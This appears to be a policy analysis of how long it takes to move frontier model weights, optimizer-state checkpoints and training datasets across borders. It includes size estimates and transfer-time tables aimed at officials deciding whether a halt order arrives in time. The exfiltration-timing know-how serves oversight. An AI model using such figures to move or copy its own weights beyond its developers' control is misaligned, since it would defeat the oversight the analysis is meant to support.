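# Time needed to move frontier model weights, optimizer state and training data across borders

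## What has to be moved and how copying time is worked out

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A company makes one by running a training program on thousands of chips for weeks or months, which produces a set of computer files. A government that orders the training to halt can send inspectors to check whether the chips have stopped. It also has to ask whether the files are already abroad, because someone who has them in another country may be able to use the model or continue training it, whatever happens at the original site.

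Governments have started to issue orders that come close to this. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on two models made by the American company Anthropic, citing national security, and Anthropic disabled both for all its customers, as DiMolfetta reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (2026). According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), legal commentators saw this as the first time export controls were enforced against access to a running model, rather than against shipments of chips or transfers of a model's files. Any customer could confirm that the service was off by trying to use it, but there is no such test for whether a copy of the files exists on a server elsewhere.

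*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes two difficulties. Once other states know that a dangerous model exists, its owner may have no way to prove that every copy is gone. The files may also have left before anyone began to watch for them. Calculating copying time does little for the first problem but helps a good deal with the second. If a copy takes 25 minutes, an order that officials spend a day drafting comes too late to stop a developer who wants to move the files. If it takes seven months, the order probably arrives in time. Officials therefore need to know which files matter, how big they are and how fast they can travel.

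### What training produces

A language model consists of parameters, the numbers it learns in training, and a relatively short program that combines them. The largest models now have trillions of parameters. To set their values, the developer first splits a large amount of text into tokens, units of about four characters of English. The model takes in a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. The training software compares the prediction with the actual next token and computes each parameter's gradient, which is the direction and strength with which a small change to that parameter would reduce the error. Another part of the software, the optimizer, uses the gradients to adjust all the parameters, and the process repeats on new text. The training data is the text plus any images, sound or video the developer adds. The weights are the file of parameter values at the end of training.

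Each cycle uses only a small sample of the data, so the gradients are noisy. To compensate, Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, stores two running averages for every parameter. The average of its recent gradients smooths the direction of the change, and the average of their squares shrinks the step for parameters whose gradients are large or erratic. These averages are the optimizer state, which is needed for training but not for running the finished model.

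A checkpoint is a saved copy of everything a developer needs to resume training, except the training data itself. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) lists the contents of a checkpoint from the Allen Institute for AI. The weights and the optimizer's two sets of averages, all equal in size, make up nearly all of the file. The rest is bookkeeping: step counters, the state of the random-number generator, the configuration, a list of the data files and the run's position in them.

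Developers save checkpoints often because large clusters break down often. All the chips in a training run work in step, so one failed machine stalls the whole job, and the work since the last checkpoint is lost. In the talk *Take a Break*, Mazzie (2026), an engineer at the memory manufacturer Micron, cites an average of 7.8 failures a day on the 16,000-chip cluster that Meta used to train Llama 3. For 100,000 chips, he projects 50 to 60 failures a day and 2,000 to 2,500 checkpoints a day to keep the lost time small. Micron sells the drives that hold checkpoints, and his projections come from a model of a cluster, so the exact numbers deserve some caution. The trend toward more failures and more frequent checkpoints is clear enough, though. At almost any moment in a large run, storage therefore holds a nearly current copy of the project that a developer could move without preparing it first.

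Lockwood, who keeps reference notes on large computing systems, adds that these copies are commonly stored at several levels. Microsoft's Nebula software, for instance, writes first to a machine's own memory, then to a drive in a neighbouring machine, and then to shared long-term storage.

### What each file allows at the destination

The weights are the most valuable file for their size. *Saving and Loading Models* (Inkawhich, 2018), the official guide for the PyTorch software library, states that only the learned parameters need to be saved to run a model. The recipient also needs the short program that defines how the parameters fit together, but its size is trivial. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, are evidence of this. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 in July 2026, people could run the model on their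 own machines and train it further (Leung, *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*, 2026).

A developer needs the full checkpoint, including the optimizer state, to continue an interrupted run exactly as before, but can make do with the weights if some instability is acceptable while a fresh optimizer builds up its averages. The sources are compatible once these two goals are separated. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) calls the optimizer state essential for restarting training and says that developers cannot leave it out of a checkpoint. *LLMTailor* (2026) reports that training can resume without the averages, but with large spikes or noisy updates. Inkawhich recommends starting new training from existing weights to save time. An official who judges a possible move should therefore not be reassured if only the weights got out, because the recipient would need some extra time and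 chip use but could still continue the project.

The receiving site does not have to be a replica of the first one either. Training software splits a model across many chips, and a checkpoint that recorded only which chip held which piece would be awkward to load on a cluster with a different layout. Tao and colleagues designed their software to label each piece by its place in the whole model, so that a run saved on one arrangement of chips can resume on another. They tested saving but do not report a timed restart on a changed layout, so the evidence that the software meets this design goal is partial.

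The training data is needed to continue the run on the same material or to start again from scratch. Restarting is the slowest use of stolen or relocated files because it repeats the whole computation, but a developer who has lost the weights or wants to train a different model can still do it. The data is also valuable on its own. Dagher (2026) reports in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that American firms already sell training data to Chinese laboratories, which use it in their own models. Most of a dataset exists before the run begins, so it could have crossed a border months before anyone thought of an order. A checkpoint, by contrast, goes out of date with every training step, and the newest one can't be moved until it has been saved.

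These files are useful only with chips, electricity and people who know how to use them. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work, while running the same model takes a cluster of only a few. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that only a handful of countries have the computing infrastructure, energy supply and technical talent for frontier development. Someone in a country with a modest data centre can therefore use a model whose weights arrive there, but may be unable to resume training from a checkpoint. The estimates below cover only the time needed to move the files. They don't account for whether the receiving site is ready to use them, which may well be the deciding factor for continued training.

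### Units

Storage engineers measure files in bytes, while network engineers measure link speeds in bits per second. A byte is eight bits. The abbreviations differ only in capitalization, with GB for gigabytes and Gb for gigabits. A terabyte (TB) is a thousand gigabytes, and a petabyte (PB) is a thousand terabytes.

ESnet's *Data Transfer Scorecard*, a reference chart from the network that links US government laboratories, gives the same transfer rates in the units used by researchers, network engineers and storage administrators. Moving 1 TB an hour takes 2.2 Gb/s on the network, or about 278 MB/s at the storage. Moving 1 PB a day takes 92.6 Gb/s, or 11.6 GB/s at the storage.

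Mixing up gigabytes and gigabits is an easy way to get an estimate wrong by a factor of eight. A 15 TB load takes 25 minutes at 10 gigabytes a second but 3 hours 20 minutes at 10 gigabits a second.

Unit prefixes can cause a smaller error. Some software counts in powers of two, so each step is 1,024 instead of 1,000. NIST's *SP 330*, the American guide to metric units, reserves giga, tera and peta for powers of ten and recommends separate names, such as gibi and tebi, for powers of two. The checkpoint that Tao and colleagues measured is 1,863 gibibytes (GiB), which is 2,001 gigabytes, or 2.0 TB. Reading the first figure as gigabytes would understate the file's size by 7%, and the same mistake at the petabyte scale would understate it by 11%. All sizes from here on use powers of ten.

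### The slowest stage sets the pace

A copy has three stages. Machines at the origin read the files from storage, a network or a vehicle takes the data across, and machines at the far end write it to storage there. Over a network the stages overlap, like a bucket chain: the first bytes arrive while the last ones are still waiting on the original drives. The chain moves as fast as its slowest member, which gives the basic rule:

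copying time = size of the files ÷ speed of the slowest stage

Copying 15 TB takes 25 minutes if the slowest stage handles 10 GB/s (15,000 GB ÷ 10 GB/s = 1,500 seconds). If the origin can read at 20 GB/s and the link can carry 10 GB/s, but the storage abroad can write at only 4 GB/s, the copy takes 3,750 seconds, a little over an hour, and doubling the link's speed would not shorten it. So the bandwidth of a data centre's connections, often the only figure an outsider can find, is not enough on its own to work out the copying time.

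Knowing the speed of every stage may still not be enough to predict the copying time. *The Petascale DTN Project* (Dart, Allcock and colleagues, 2021) describes how four American supercomputing centres set out to make transfers of 1 PB a week routine, which takes about 13.25 Gb/s around the clock. They succeeded, but one centre first found that its storage and network components each met the target in separate tests while the complete storage-to-storage copy fell short. Only a simpler design for the servers connecting storage and network fixed the problem. Jisc, which runs the research network of British universities, similarly warns that the figures in its chart of sizes and speeds, taken from an ESnet article, assume ideal conditions and sole use of the link.

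The rule therefore gives a minimum copying time. A real copy may take longer, sometimes much longer, but it cannot finish faster than the slowest stage allows. This minimum is the right starting figure for an official who asks whether the files could already be gone, because a full copy cannot have finished any sooner. It is a poor guide to when a copy will probably be complete.

The same rule applies to carrying drives, with one adjustment. Carrying 150 TB on a ten-hour trip moves data at about 4.2 GB/s, equal to a network link running steadily at 33 Gb/s. But if the courier waits until all the drives are full, and nobody at the other end can start reading until the courier arrives, the three stages no longer overlap. Their times add up, so the total can be up to three times the floor.

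### Four standard loads

Real projects differ in size and rarely publish the details, so it helps to use four round quantities and scale from them. The smallest, 1.5 TB, represents the released weights of a very large open model. It is based on Kimi K3, whose 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.56 TB according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. The next, 15 TB, is a full checkpoint of a one-trillion-parameter model, assuming roughly 15 bytes per parameter. *TierCheck* (2026) counts 14 bytes, and Lockwood suggests 16 as a rule of thumb. The third, 150 TB, is either the checkpoint of a model ten times larger or a large collection of text. The last, 5 PB, represents a multimodal dataset, which includes images, audio or video as well as text.

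| Load | What it stands for | At 1 TB an hour | At 1 PB a week | At 10 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 TB | Released weights of a very large open model | 1.5 hours | 15 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| 15 TB | Full checkpoint, one trillion parameters | 15 hours | 2.5 hours | 25 minutes |
| 150 TB | Full checkpoint, ten trillion parameters, or a large text corpus | 6 days | 25 hours | 4 hours 10 minutes |
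| 5 PB | Multimodal dataset | 7 months | 5 weeks | 5 days 19 hours |

Each time is a minimum that assumes the slowest stage of the copy sustains the speed at the head of the column. Times scale in proportion to size, so a 45 TB checkpoint takes three times as long as the 15 TB one. Size affects the times in the table more than speed does, because the multimodal dataset is more than 3,000 times the size of the weights, while the fastest column is 36 times as fast as the slowest. Copying the weights takes no more than a morning at the slowest speed shown, while the dataset takes most of a week at the fastest.

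## How large the weights and the training checkpoint are

The size of a model file is approximately the number of parameters times the number of bytes stored for each one. A trillion parameters at one byte each take up 1 TB. Outsiders may know neither number. Companies that publish their weights also publish the parameter count, but the leading American companies mostly keep it secret. The bytes per parameter depend on what the file is for. A file for running a model can use as little as about half a byte per parameter, while a file for resuming training can use 14, so files for the same model can differ in size by a factor of about 25.

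### Released weights

Precision is the number of bits used to store each value. Training usually needs 16 or 32 bits per value. Developers often round a finished model's weights to 8 or even 4 bits, which is called quantization, because the smaller model needs fewer chips to run and gives nearly the same answers.

*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) lists Kimi K3 as the largest open-weight release as of late July 2026. Willison noted that its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.56 TB, which is about 4.5 bits each. According to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, the weights are in a 4-bit format. Multiplying the parameter count by exactly 4 bits gives 1.40 TB, which leaves about 0.16 TB of the file unexplained.

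Most of it comes from parts of the model that Moonshot did not round. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. In nearly every layer, most of the parameters are in 896 blocks called experts, and the model uses only 16 of them for each token, along with a core that it always uses. Moonshot says 104 billion parameters are active for each token, which fits a core of about 55 billion parameters plus 16/896 of the remaining 2,745 billion. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI hardware, reports from the model's configuration file that the core stays unrounded. If the core uses 16 bits per value, it takes up 0.11 TB. The experts use 4 bits per value plus an 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 values, so they average 4.25 bits per value and take up 1.46 TB. The total is 1.57 TB, within 1% of the actual file size.

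DeepSeek V4 Pro, from another Chinese developer, has almost the same ratio. NVIDIA's catalogue page *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* lists 1.6 trillion parameters, and *Massive Scale and Efficiency Architecture* gives the download as 865 GB, or 0.54 bytes per parameter. The smaller Flash version has 284 billion parameters in 160 GB, or 0.56 bytes each. A good working figure for a 4-bit release of this type is therefore 0.55 TB per trillion parameters.

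DeepSeek also publishes the base version of V4 Pro, the model before the last stages of training. According to SemiAnalysis, the base version uses 8-bit values, while the final version uses 4-bit values for the experts and mostly 8-bit values elsewhere. The base version should therefore take up about 1.6 TB, nearly twice as much as the final version, with the same number of parameters. The table shows the sizes of both companies' models at each precision.

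| Precision | Bytes per parameter | DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion) | Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual release, mostly 4-bit | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.87 TB | 1.56 TB |
| 8-bit | 1 | 1.6 TB | 2.8 TB |
| 16-bit | 2 | 3.2 TB | 5.6 TB |
| 32-bit | 4 | 6.4 TB | 11.2 TB |

The size of the weights file depends on both the parameter count and the precision at which the parameters are stored. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, according to NVIDIA, so its weights would take up about 1.3 TB at 4 bits and 2.4 TB at 8 bits. An analyst who doesn't know the precision should use both sizes.

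Developers usually advertise a mixture-of-experts model's active parameters next to the total, because the active ones determine how much computation each token takes. The file size depends on the total, because the file has to contain every expert, including those that a given token doesn't use. Calculating K3's file size from its 104 billion active parameters would underestimate it by a factor of 27.

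The 4-bit size is the right one for estimating the earliest time a working model could be abroad, even if the developer has never released a 4-bit version. Rounding the weights to 4 bits can reduce quality somewhat. Moonshot limited the loss by simulating the rounding during the later stages of training, so that the model adapted to it.

### What a checkpoint adds

A training program holds several numbers in memory for every parameter. Lockwood's *A closer look at "training" a trillion-parameter model on Frontier* lists them for a typical run with the Adam optimizer. The last column of the table follows from what each number does.

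| Number held for each parameter | Bytes | Does a checkpoint need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Working copy of the weight, 16-bit | 2 | No, but some programs save it |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 | No |
| Precise copy of the weight, 32-bit | 4 | Yes |
| Average of recent gradients, 32-bit | 4 | Yes |
| Average of squared gradients, 32-bit | 4 | Yes |

The training program keeps two copies of each weight. The chips calculate with the 16-bit copy because this is faster and takes less memory, but 16 bits are too coarse to record the small changes made during training. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next value after 1 is about 1.008. If the optimizer tried to raise a weight of 1 by 0.0001, the result would round back to 1, and the weight would still be 1 after a thousand such steps. The 32-bit copy is precise enough to add up these changes, and after each step the program rounds it to produce a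 new 16-bit copy.

A checkpoint can omit the gradient, which is not needed after the optimizer applies it, and the working copy of the weights, which the program can recreate from the more precise copy. This leaves 12 bytes per parameter, or 12 TB for a one-trillion-parameter model. Saving the working copy as well brings the total to 14 bytes per parameter, the figure in *TierCheck*. Lockwood's rule of thumb of 16 bytes equals the total in memory, including the gradient.

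Training memory can be a poor guide to file size. In the study that Lockwood examined, researchers who used the American supercomputer Frontier put the memory needed to train a one-trillion-parameter model at 24 TB, or 24 bytes per parameter. Lockwood could account for only 14 of those bytes from the items they listed. A checkpoint from such a run could be half the size of the 24 TB memory figure.

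Not every developer uses Adam. Moonshot trained its one-trillion-parameter Kimi K2 with a version of Muon, a newer optimizer that stores less. *Kimi K2* (2025), the company's technical report, sets out the procedure. For each matrix of weights W, the optimizer keeps one running total M of the gradients G:

M(new) = μ × M(old) + G

Here μ is slightly below 1, so older gradients fade out. Muon then runs a short series of matrix multiplications on M, which evens out the strength of the update across different directions, and subtracts a small multiple of the result from W. This evening-out does much the same job as Adam's second average, but Muon recomputes it from M at every step, so it has nothing more to store.

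With 32-bit values, a Muon checkpoint therefore needs 4 bytes for the weight and 4 for the running total, or 8 bytes per parameter. The saving applies to weights that form matrices, which are the great majority, and developers usually train the rest with Adam. Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, so its checkpoint would be about 8.3 TB, compared with 12.5 TB under Adam. Moonshot used another variant of Muon for K3, so that model's checkpoint would be about 22 TB instead of 34 TB. These sizes are calculated, because Moonshot publishes the weights but not the size of its checkpoints.

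Other large projects may not have made the same switch. *Dion3* (2026), which proposes a cheaper relative of Muon, attributes Moonshot's success with Muon to several favourable circumstances, including that its models consist mostly of small matrices, which keeps the extra multiplications manageable, and that the way it spreads a model across chips happens to suit Muon. Developers with other designs may find Muon's overhead too high. When the optimizer is unknown, 8 bytes per parameter is a sensible low estimate and 14 a sensible high one.

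### Benchmark files and real ones

The best-known public figures for checkpoint sizes come from MLCommons, the industry consortium that runs the MLPerf benchmarks. In its storage test, companies save and load simulated checkpoints for models of four sizes. The checkpoints are 105 GB for 8 billion parameters, 912 GB for 70 billion, 5.29 TB for 405 billion and 15 TB for one trillion. Optimizer state makes up 13.2 TB of the largest.

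The checkpoints of the three smaller models take up about 13 bytes per parameter, slightly less than 14. Binary units would explain the difference, if MLCommons used them. Seventy billion parameters at 14 bytes each take up 980 GB, or 913 GiB, and the other two sizes match about as closely. In that case, the files would contain the 16-bit working copy and the three 32-bit numbers from the table above for each parameter.

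This also explains an apparent disagreement over how much of a checkpoint is optimizer state. MLCommons puts the share at almost nine-tenths, while the checkpoint that Tao and colleagues describe has weights and two averages of equal size, which makes the share two-thirds. MLCommons's figures make sense if it counts the precise copy of the weights as optimizer state. In its 8-billion-parameter file, the optimizer takes up 90 GB of 105 GB, or 12 parts in 14. Whether the weights are a small fraction of a checkpoint therefore depends on which copy is counted as the weights.

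For the one-trillion-parameter model, MLCommons gives 15 TB, but *The MLPerf Storage Benchmark and Lustre*, a talk for storage developers by Wilson and De Salvador, gives 18 TB. The two sources agree on the sizes of the other three models. The talk also lists the dimensions of the model's layers, which multiply out to about 1.18 trillion parameters rather than one trillion. At 14 bytes each, these take up 16.6 TB, or 15.4 thousand GiB, which fits MLCommons's 15 TB if that figure is also in binary units. The optimizer's part comes to 13.2 thousand GiB, the same number that MLCommons gives. The 18 TB figure would need 15 or 16 bytes per parameter, and neither source explains the extra bytes. The difference of about 20% is small next to the uncertainty about the optimizer or about a secret model's parameter count.

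The gap between two tests of a 405-billion-parameter model is much larger. StorageReview's *Scaling AI Checkpoints* reports a test of two drives with 1,636 GB checkpoints, less than a third of MLCommons's 5.29 TB for a model of the same size. StorageReview says that its files include the optimizer state, but 1,636 GB allows only 4 bytes per parameter. That is enough for 32-bit weights alone, or for 16-bit weights and a single 16-bit average, but not for weights and Adam's two averages at 32 bits. The test ran on a simulated system of 8 graphics processors, and the drives' manufacturer, Solidigm, sponsored it. Its results may be good for comparing drives, but its file size is not a sound estimate for a real run of that scale.

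Evidence from real runs is harder to find because developers rarely publish the sizes of their checkpoints. *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training* (Lockwood, 2025) surveys more than 85,000 checkpoints from 40 production runs on 18 clusters. Lockwood could observe them through his employer, VAST Data, which sells storage systems to AI cloud providers. Each run used more than 1,024 graphics processors, and the models ranged from 45 billion to over one trillion parameters.

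VAST could see the files arriving but did not know which models they belonged to. Lockwood estimated the size of each run's checkpoints and divided by an assumed 14 bytes per parameter to get the parameter count, with an uncertainty that he puts at about 15% either way. The survey therefore does not test the 14-byte figure. Reversing his calculation recovers the observed checkpoint sizes, which ran from about 0.6 TB to more than 14 TB by October 2025, so the 15 TB standard load is close to what developers were already saving routinely.

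Lockwood also explains why the number of chips is a poor guide to checkpoint size. Large runs keep several identical copies of the model on different groups of chips, with each group working on different data, but a checkpoint needs only one copy. A developer who doubles the cluster to train the same model faster has twice as many copies in memory and a checkpoint of the same size.

The total volume of checkpoints is also a poor guide to how much data must move. MLCommons calculates that a 100,000-chip cluster training a one-trillion-parameter model could write 14 PB of checkpoints a day if it saved 15 TB every 90 seconds. But a developer needs only the latest 15 TB checkpoint to resume training elsewhere. In practice, shared storage also receives checkpoints much less often. In one 800-billion-parameter run that Lockwood observed, they arrived every 40 minutes.

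### Models whose size is secret

For closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, parameter counts have to be estimated from indirect evidence. The first version of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (April 2026), by Bojie Li, chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval of 3.2 to 28.7 trillion. Critics soon found serious problems with that estimate, and Li has since halved it.

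The method rests on the idea that a model needs room to store facts. Better training can teach a small model to reason well, but an obscure date can't be worked out from first principles, so the model either has it somewhere in its parameters or doesn't. Li wrote a quiz of 1,400 factual questions in seven levels of obscurity, such as the founding year of a little-known university or the research field of a particular computer scientist. He gave it to open-weight models of known size and fitted a straight line:

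quiz score = α × log₁₀(parameters) + β

In the revised version, the line covers 93 models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, and each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points to the score. Li estimates the size of a closed model by giving it the same quiz and reading the parameter count off the line.

The fit is good, but the logarithm makes the estimates sensitive to small differences in score. A difference of 16 points corresponds to a factor of ten in parameter count, so a difference of 2 points changes the estimate by about a third. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 80.5%, which gives estimates of 4.7 and 3.5 trillion parameters. Small decisions about scoring can easily change a result by 2 points.

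Benjamin and Lawrence, in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran Li's code and found two main faults. First, the original scoring subtracted points for wrong answers, but the code then raised any negative score for a level to zero, contrary to the paper's description. Small models guess wrongly a lot, so this raised their scores and flattened the line relating score to parameter count, which made a high score translate into a much larger parameter count. Second, about 9% of the quiz questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, often because several researchers or places shared a name. With both faults corrected, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence do not recommend that number either, and present it as evidence that the result depends too heavily on choices of method.

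Li accepted most of this. He replied that he had produced the paper, code and data with AI agents in about four days. He also published estimates for GPT-5.5 under different scoring rules, which ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, and concluded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. His revision drops the penalty for wrong answers and removes 89 ambiguous questions. It estimates that GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

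The revised interval deserves more trust than the first, but it still has two weaknesses. Only two of the open models used for the fit have more than about a trillion parameters, so the estimates for the largest closed models extrapolate beyond most of the data. Kimi K3 would be a good test because its size is public and well above that range, but it came out after the models in Li's set. The method also underestimates the size of models that refuse questions they could have answered correctly, so its estimates for them are lower bounds. Li estimates Claude Opus 4.6 at about 1.3 trillion parameters and the later Opus 4.8 at 236 billion, and he attributes the drop to more frequent refusals rather than a smaller model.

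Uncertainty about GPT-5.5's parameter count matters more for the training checkpoint than for the weights. Across Li's interval, the weights would take up between 0.8 and 8 TB at 4 bits. Even 8 TB takes only 14 minutes to copy at 10 GB/s, so an official would reach the same conclusion at either end of the interval. An Adam checkpoint at 14 bytes per parameter would be between 21 and 211 TB, which would take one to nine days to move at 1 TB an hour. The parameter count could then determine whether an order arrives in time, so an official should ask the developer for it instead of relying on a quiz-based estimate.

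### Sizes for three models, and the cost of leaving the optimizer state behind

| Parameters | Weights, mostly 4-bit | Weights, 16-bit | Checkpoint with Muon (8 bytes) | Checkpoint with Adam (12 to 14 bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 0.55 TB | 2 TB | 8 TB | 12 to 14 TB |
| 2.8 trillion | 1.56 TB | 5.6 TB | 22 TB | 34 to 39 TB |
| 10 trillion | 5.5 TB | 20 TB | 80 TB | 120 to 140 TB |

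The standard loads of 15 TB and 150 TB are slightly larger than the figures in the Adam column. They are reasonable for a developer who moves everything but too large for an official who needs to know the earliest possible completion time. A Muon checkpoint would take about half as long to copy, and the 16-bit weights alone about a seventh as long.

How long a run resumed from the weights alone stays unstable depends on how quickly it builds up a new optimizer state. The procedure in *Kimi K2* starts with Muon's momentum, M, at zero, so every run has to build it up from the gradients. With μ at 0.95, a common setting, M reaches 90% of its normal size after about 45 steps. Adam's average of squared gradients takes about 2,300 steps to get that far at the usual default, which keeps 99.9% of the old value at each step. Kimi K2's training took on the order of 200,000 steps, so rebuilding would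 take around 1% of such a run with Adam and far less with Muon.

The model also continues to learn during those steps. However, Adam divides each update by the square root of its second average, which is erratic when it covers only a few gradients. Some parameters then move much too far, which is a likely cause of the loss spikes that *LLMTailor* reports. Developers handle the same problem at the start of any run by taking smaller steps until the averages settle. A bad spike could still force them to go back to the saved weights and try again, so recovery may take longer than the step count suggests.

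Rounding the weights to 4 bits discards the fine differences that the 32-bit copy had built up, and unlike the averages, these do not come back when training restarts. People do train published 4-bit models further, but a developer who wanted to continue the original run would have good reason to take at least the 16-bit weights. For a ten-trillion-parameter model, the 16-bit weights take up 20 TB and can be copied in 33 minutes at 10 GB/s, compared with almost four hours for the full 140 TB checkpoint.

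## How large the training data is and how much of it must travel

The sizes of the weights and the checkpoint follow from the number of parameters, but the size of the training data doesn't. A developer can train a small model on a large dataset, or several models on the same one. Estimates for a single project range from tens of terabytes to many petabytes, partly because people use "training data" for three things: the raw collection, the cleaned data that a developer selects from it, and the tokenized files that many training programs read.

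### From web pages to token files

Raw text data consists mostly of web pages as a crawler downloaded them, including page code, menus, advertisements and many copies of the same article. The non-profit Common Crawl publishes a new snapshot of the web about once a month. Its January 2026 snapshot was roughly 400 TB uncompressed, so a dozen of that size would total nearly 5 PB.

Developers extract the text from these pages, remove duplicates and discard most of what is left. WanJuan-CC, an English web corpus, contains about 1.5% of the raw material it was built from. FineWeb, a public corpus from the company Hugging Face, contains 15 trillion tokens of cleaned web text and takes up 44 TB on disk. Many developers then select further. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, describes sorting 6.75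 trillion tokens of web text into five quality tiers. The top two hold 1.9 trillion tokens, or 28%.

In the last step, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The size of the vocabulary determines how many bytes each number needs. Two bytes can represent 65,536 different values, which is just enough for the smallest K2-Horizon model and its vocabulary of 64,256 tokens. The larger K2-Horizon models have 250,624 tokens in their vocabulary, and software normally stores numbers of that size in 4 bytes. The tokenized files for a typical large run are therefore:

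15 trillion tokens × 4 bytes = 60 TB

Uncompressed text happens to take up about as much space as token numbers. In *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) measured how much text each token covers, using the tokenizer for Trinity Large, an open model from the American company Arcee AI. A token covered 4.84 bytes of English web text, 3.98 bytes of French and 3.67 bytes of the step-by-step reasoning that developers now add to their data. For Chinese, they measured 1.38 characters per token, or about 4.1 bytes, because most Chinese characters take 3 bytes each. Four bytes per token is therefore a good working figure for a mixed corpus in either form.

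Compression can reduce this considerably. FineWeb takes up 44 TB, or 2.9 bytes per token, because Hugging Face distributes it in a compressed format. The five-part mathematics collection released with K2-Horizon holds about 3.3 trillion tokens in 4.46 TB, or 1.3 bytes per token. At that rate, fifteen trillion tokens would need only 20 TB. Most corpora would not compress so well, because the mathematics collection consists of model-written solutions that resemble one another, and repetitive text compresses best. Even so, an official estimating the earliest possible finishing time should assume that a text corpus has been compressed to about a third of its uncompressed size.

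Only one of the layers has to be moved. Sirovatka and colleagues' software read cleaned text and tokenized it during training, so they needed no tokenized files. A developer who has tokenized files can continue the run from those without moving the text.

### Token counts for recent models

The largest American companies keep their token counts secret, as they do their parameter counts, but developers of open models often publish their token counts. *Kimi K2* reports 15.5 trillion tokens for that model, and Trinity Large was trained on 17 trillion. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company SK Telecom, reports 8.2 trillion. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, reports 30 trillion for the larger of two models and 48 trillion for the smaller, which was trained on far more material that mixed text with images, sound and video. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026),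 from the software company JetBrains, and *Motif 3* (2026), from another Korean developer, report counts within this range. Kimi K2, K2-Horizon and A.X K2 are unrelated despite their names.

| Model | Tokens | Size at 4 bytes per token | Copying time at 1 PB a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 | 8.2 trillion | 33 TB | 5.5 hours |
| Mellum2 | 10.6 trillion | 42 TB | 7 hours |
| Motif 3 | 12.5 trillion | 50 TB | 8.4 hours |
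| K2-Horizon, largest model | 15.1 trillion | 60 TB | 10 hours |
| Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | 62 TB | 10.4 hours |
| Trinity Large | 17 trillion | 68 TB | 11.4 hours |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro, text only | 27 trillion | 108 TB | 18 hours |

The standard load of 150 TB is larger than all of these. It corresponds to about 37 trillion tokens.

Token counts measure size only roughly, because a tokenizer with longer tokens needs fewer of them for the same text. Motif 3's developers calculate that their 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers they compared. A count also includes repeats if a run reads some documents more than once, and leaves out data that the developer prepared but didn't use. Sirovatka and colleagues trained on 17 trillion tokens from a mix of 20 trillion. These errors are perhaps 20%, which makes little difference when the copy takes less than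 a day.

### Images, sound and video

Images take up far more bytes per token than text. MiMo-V2.6 turns each square of 1,024 pixels (32 × 32) into one token. A photograph in a common compressed format takes up about 2 bits per pixel, so an image token represents about 256 bytes of data, roughly 60 times as much as a text token. Developers can't always save space by storing the tokens instead of the pictures. Xiaomi, for example, trained the model's image encoder together with the rest of the model, so the tokens for a given picture changed during training.

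Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2.6-Flash, the smaller of its two models, on 22 trillion tokens in the stage that combined text, images, sound and video. If all of those tokens had come from photographs, the data would have taken up 5.6 PB. The real total must be lower, because text and video take up fewer bytes per token. Even if photographs made up only a tenth of the tokens, they would take up more than 0.5 PB, about five times as much as the text from the first stage.

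Audio takes up less space than video, but a large collection can still reach hundreds of terabytes. Xiaomi used 20 million hours of recordings to train the component that converts audio into tokens. At 64 kilobits per second, a modest quality for compressed audio, those recordings would take up 576 TB. The component represents each second of audio as 500 tokens, which are small numbers. At 2 bytes per token, the same recordings would take up about 72 TB. The encoder inside the component has 308 million parameters and takes up a little over 1 GB. A developer who moves the encoder can leave the recordings behind, unless the project abroad needs to train a new one.

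Video is the largest category. In January 2025, NVIDIA announced Cosmos, a set of models that generate video for training robots and self-driving cars, and said it had started from 20 million hours of footage. Thompson (2025), an independent analyst, estimates in *NVIDIA Cosmos video dataset* that this footage totals 45 PB, assuming an average of 5 megabits per second, or 2.25 GB an hour. NVIDIA cut the footage into clips and kept about 100 million of them, each 2 to 60 seconds long, for the main training. At an average of 30 seconds, these clips come to 833,000 hours and 1.9 PB, and another 10 million clips for later training bring the total to about 2 PB.

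The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on the assumed clip length and bit rate. If the average clip lasted 10 seconds instead of 30, the filtered set would be about 0.7 PB. If the average bit rate were 15 megabits per second, closer to that of high-resolution footage, it would be about 6 PB. Thompson points out that NVIDIA's own count of 9,000 trillion tokens in the raw footage is close to the estimate on the page. This supports the assumptions about resolution and frame rate but has no bearing on the bit rate, which determines the file size. The size estimate is therefore good to within a factor of about three. Storing tokens instead of video wouldn't help much, because on Thompson's figures each token corresponds to about 5 bytes of compressed video and could take up to 4 bytes to store.

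### Data for reinforcement learning

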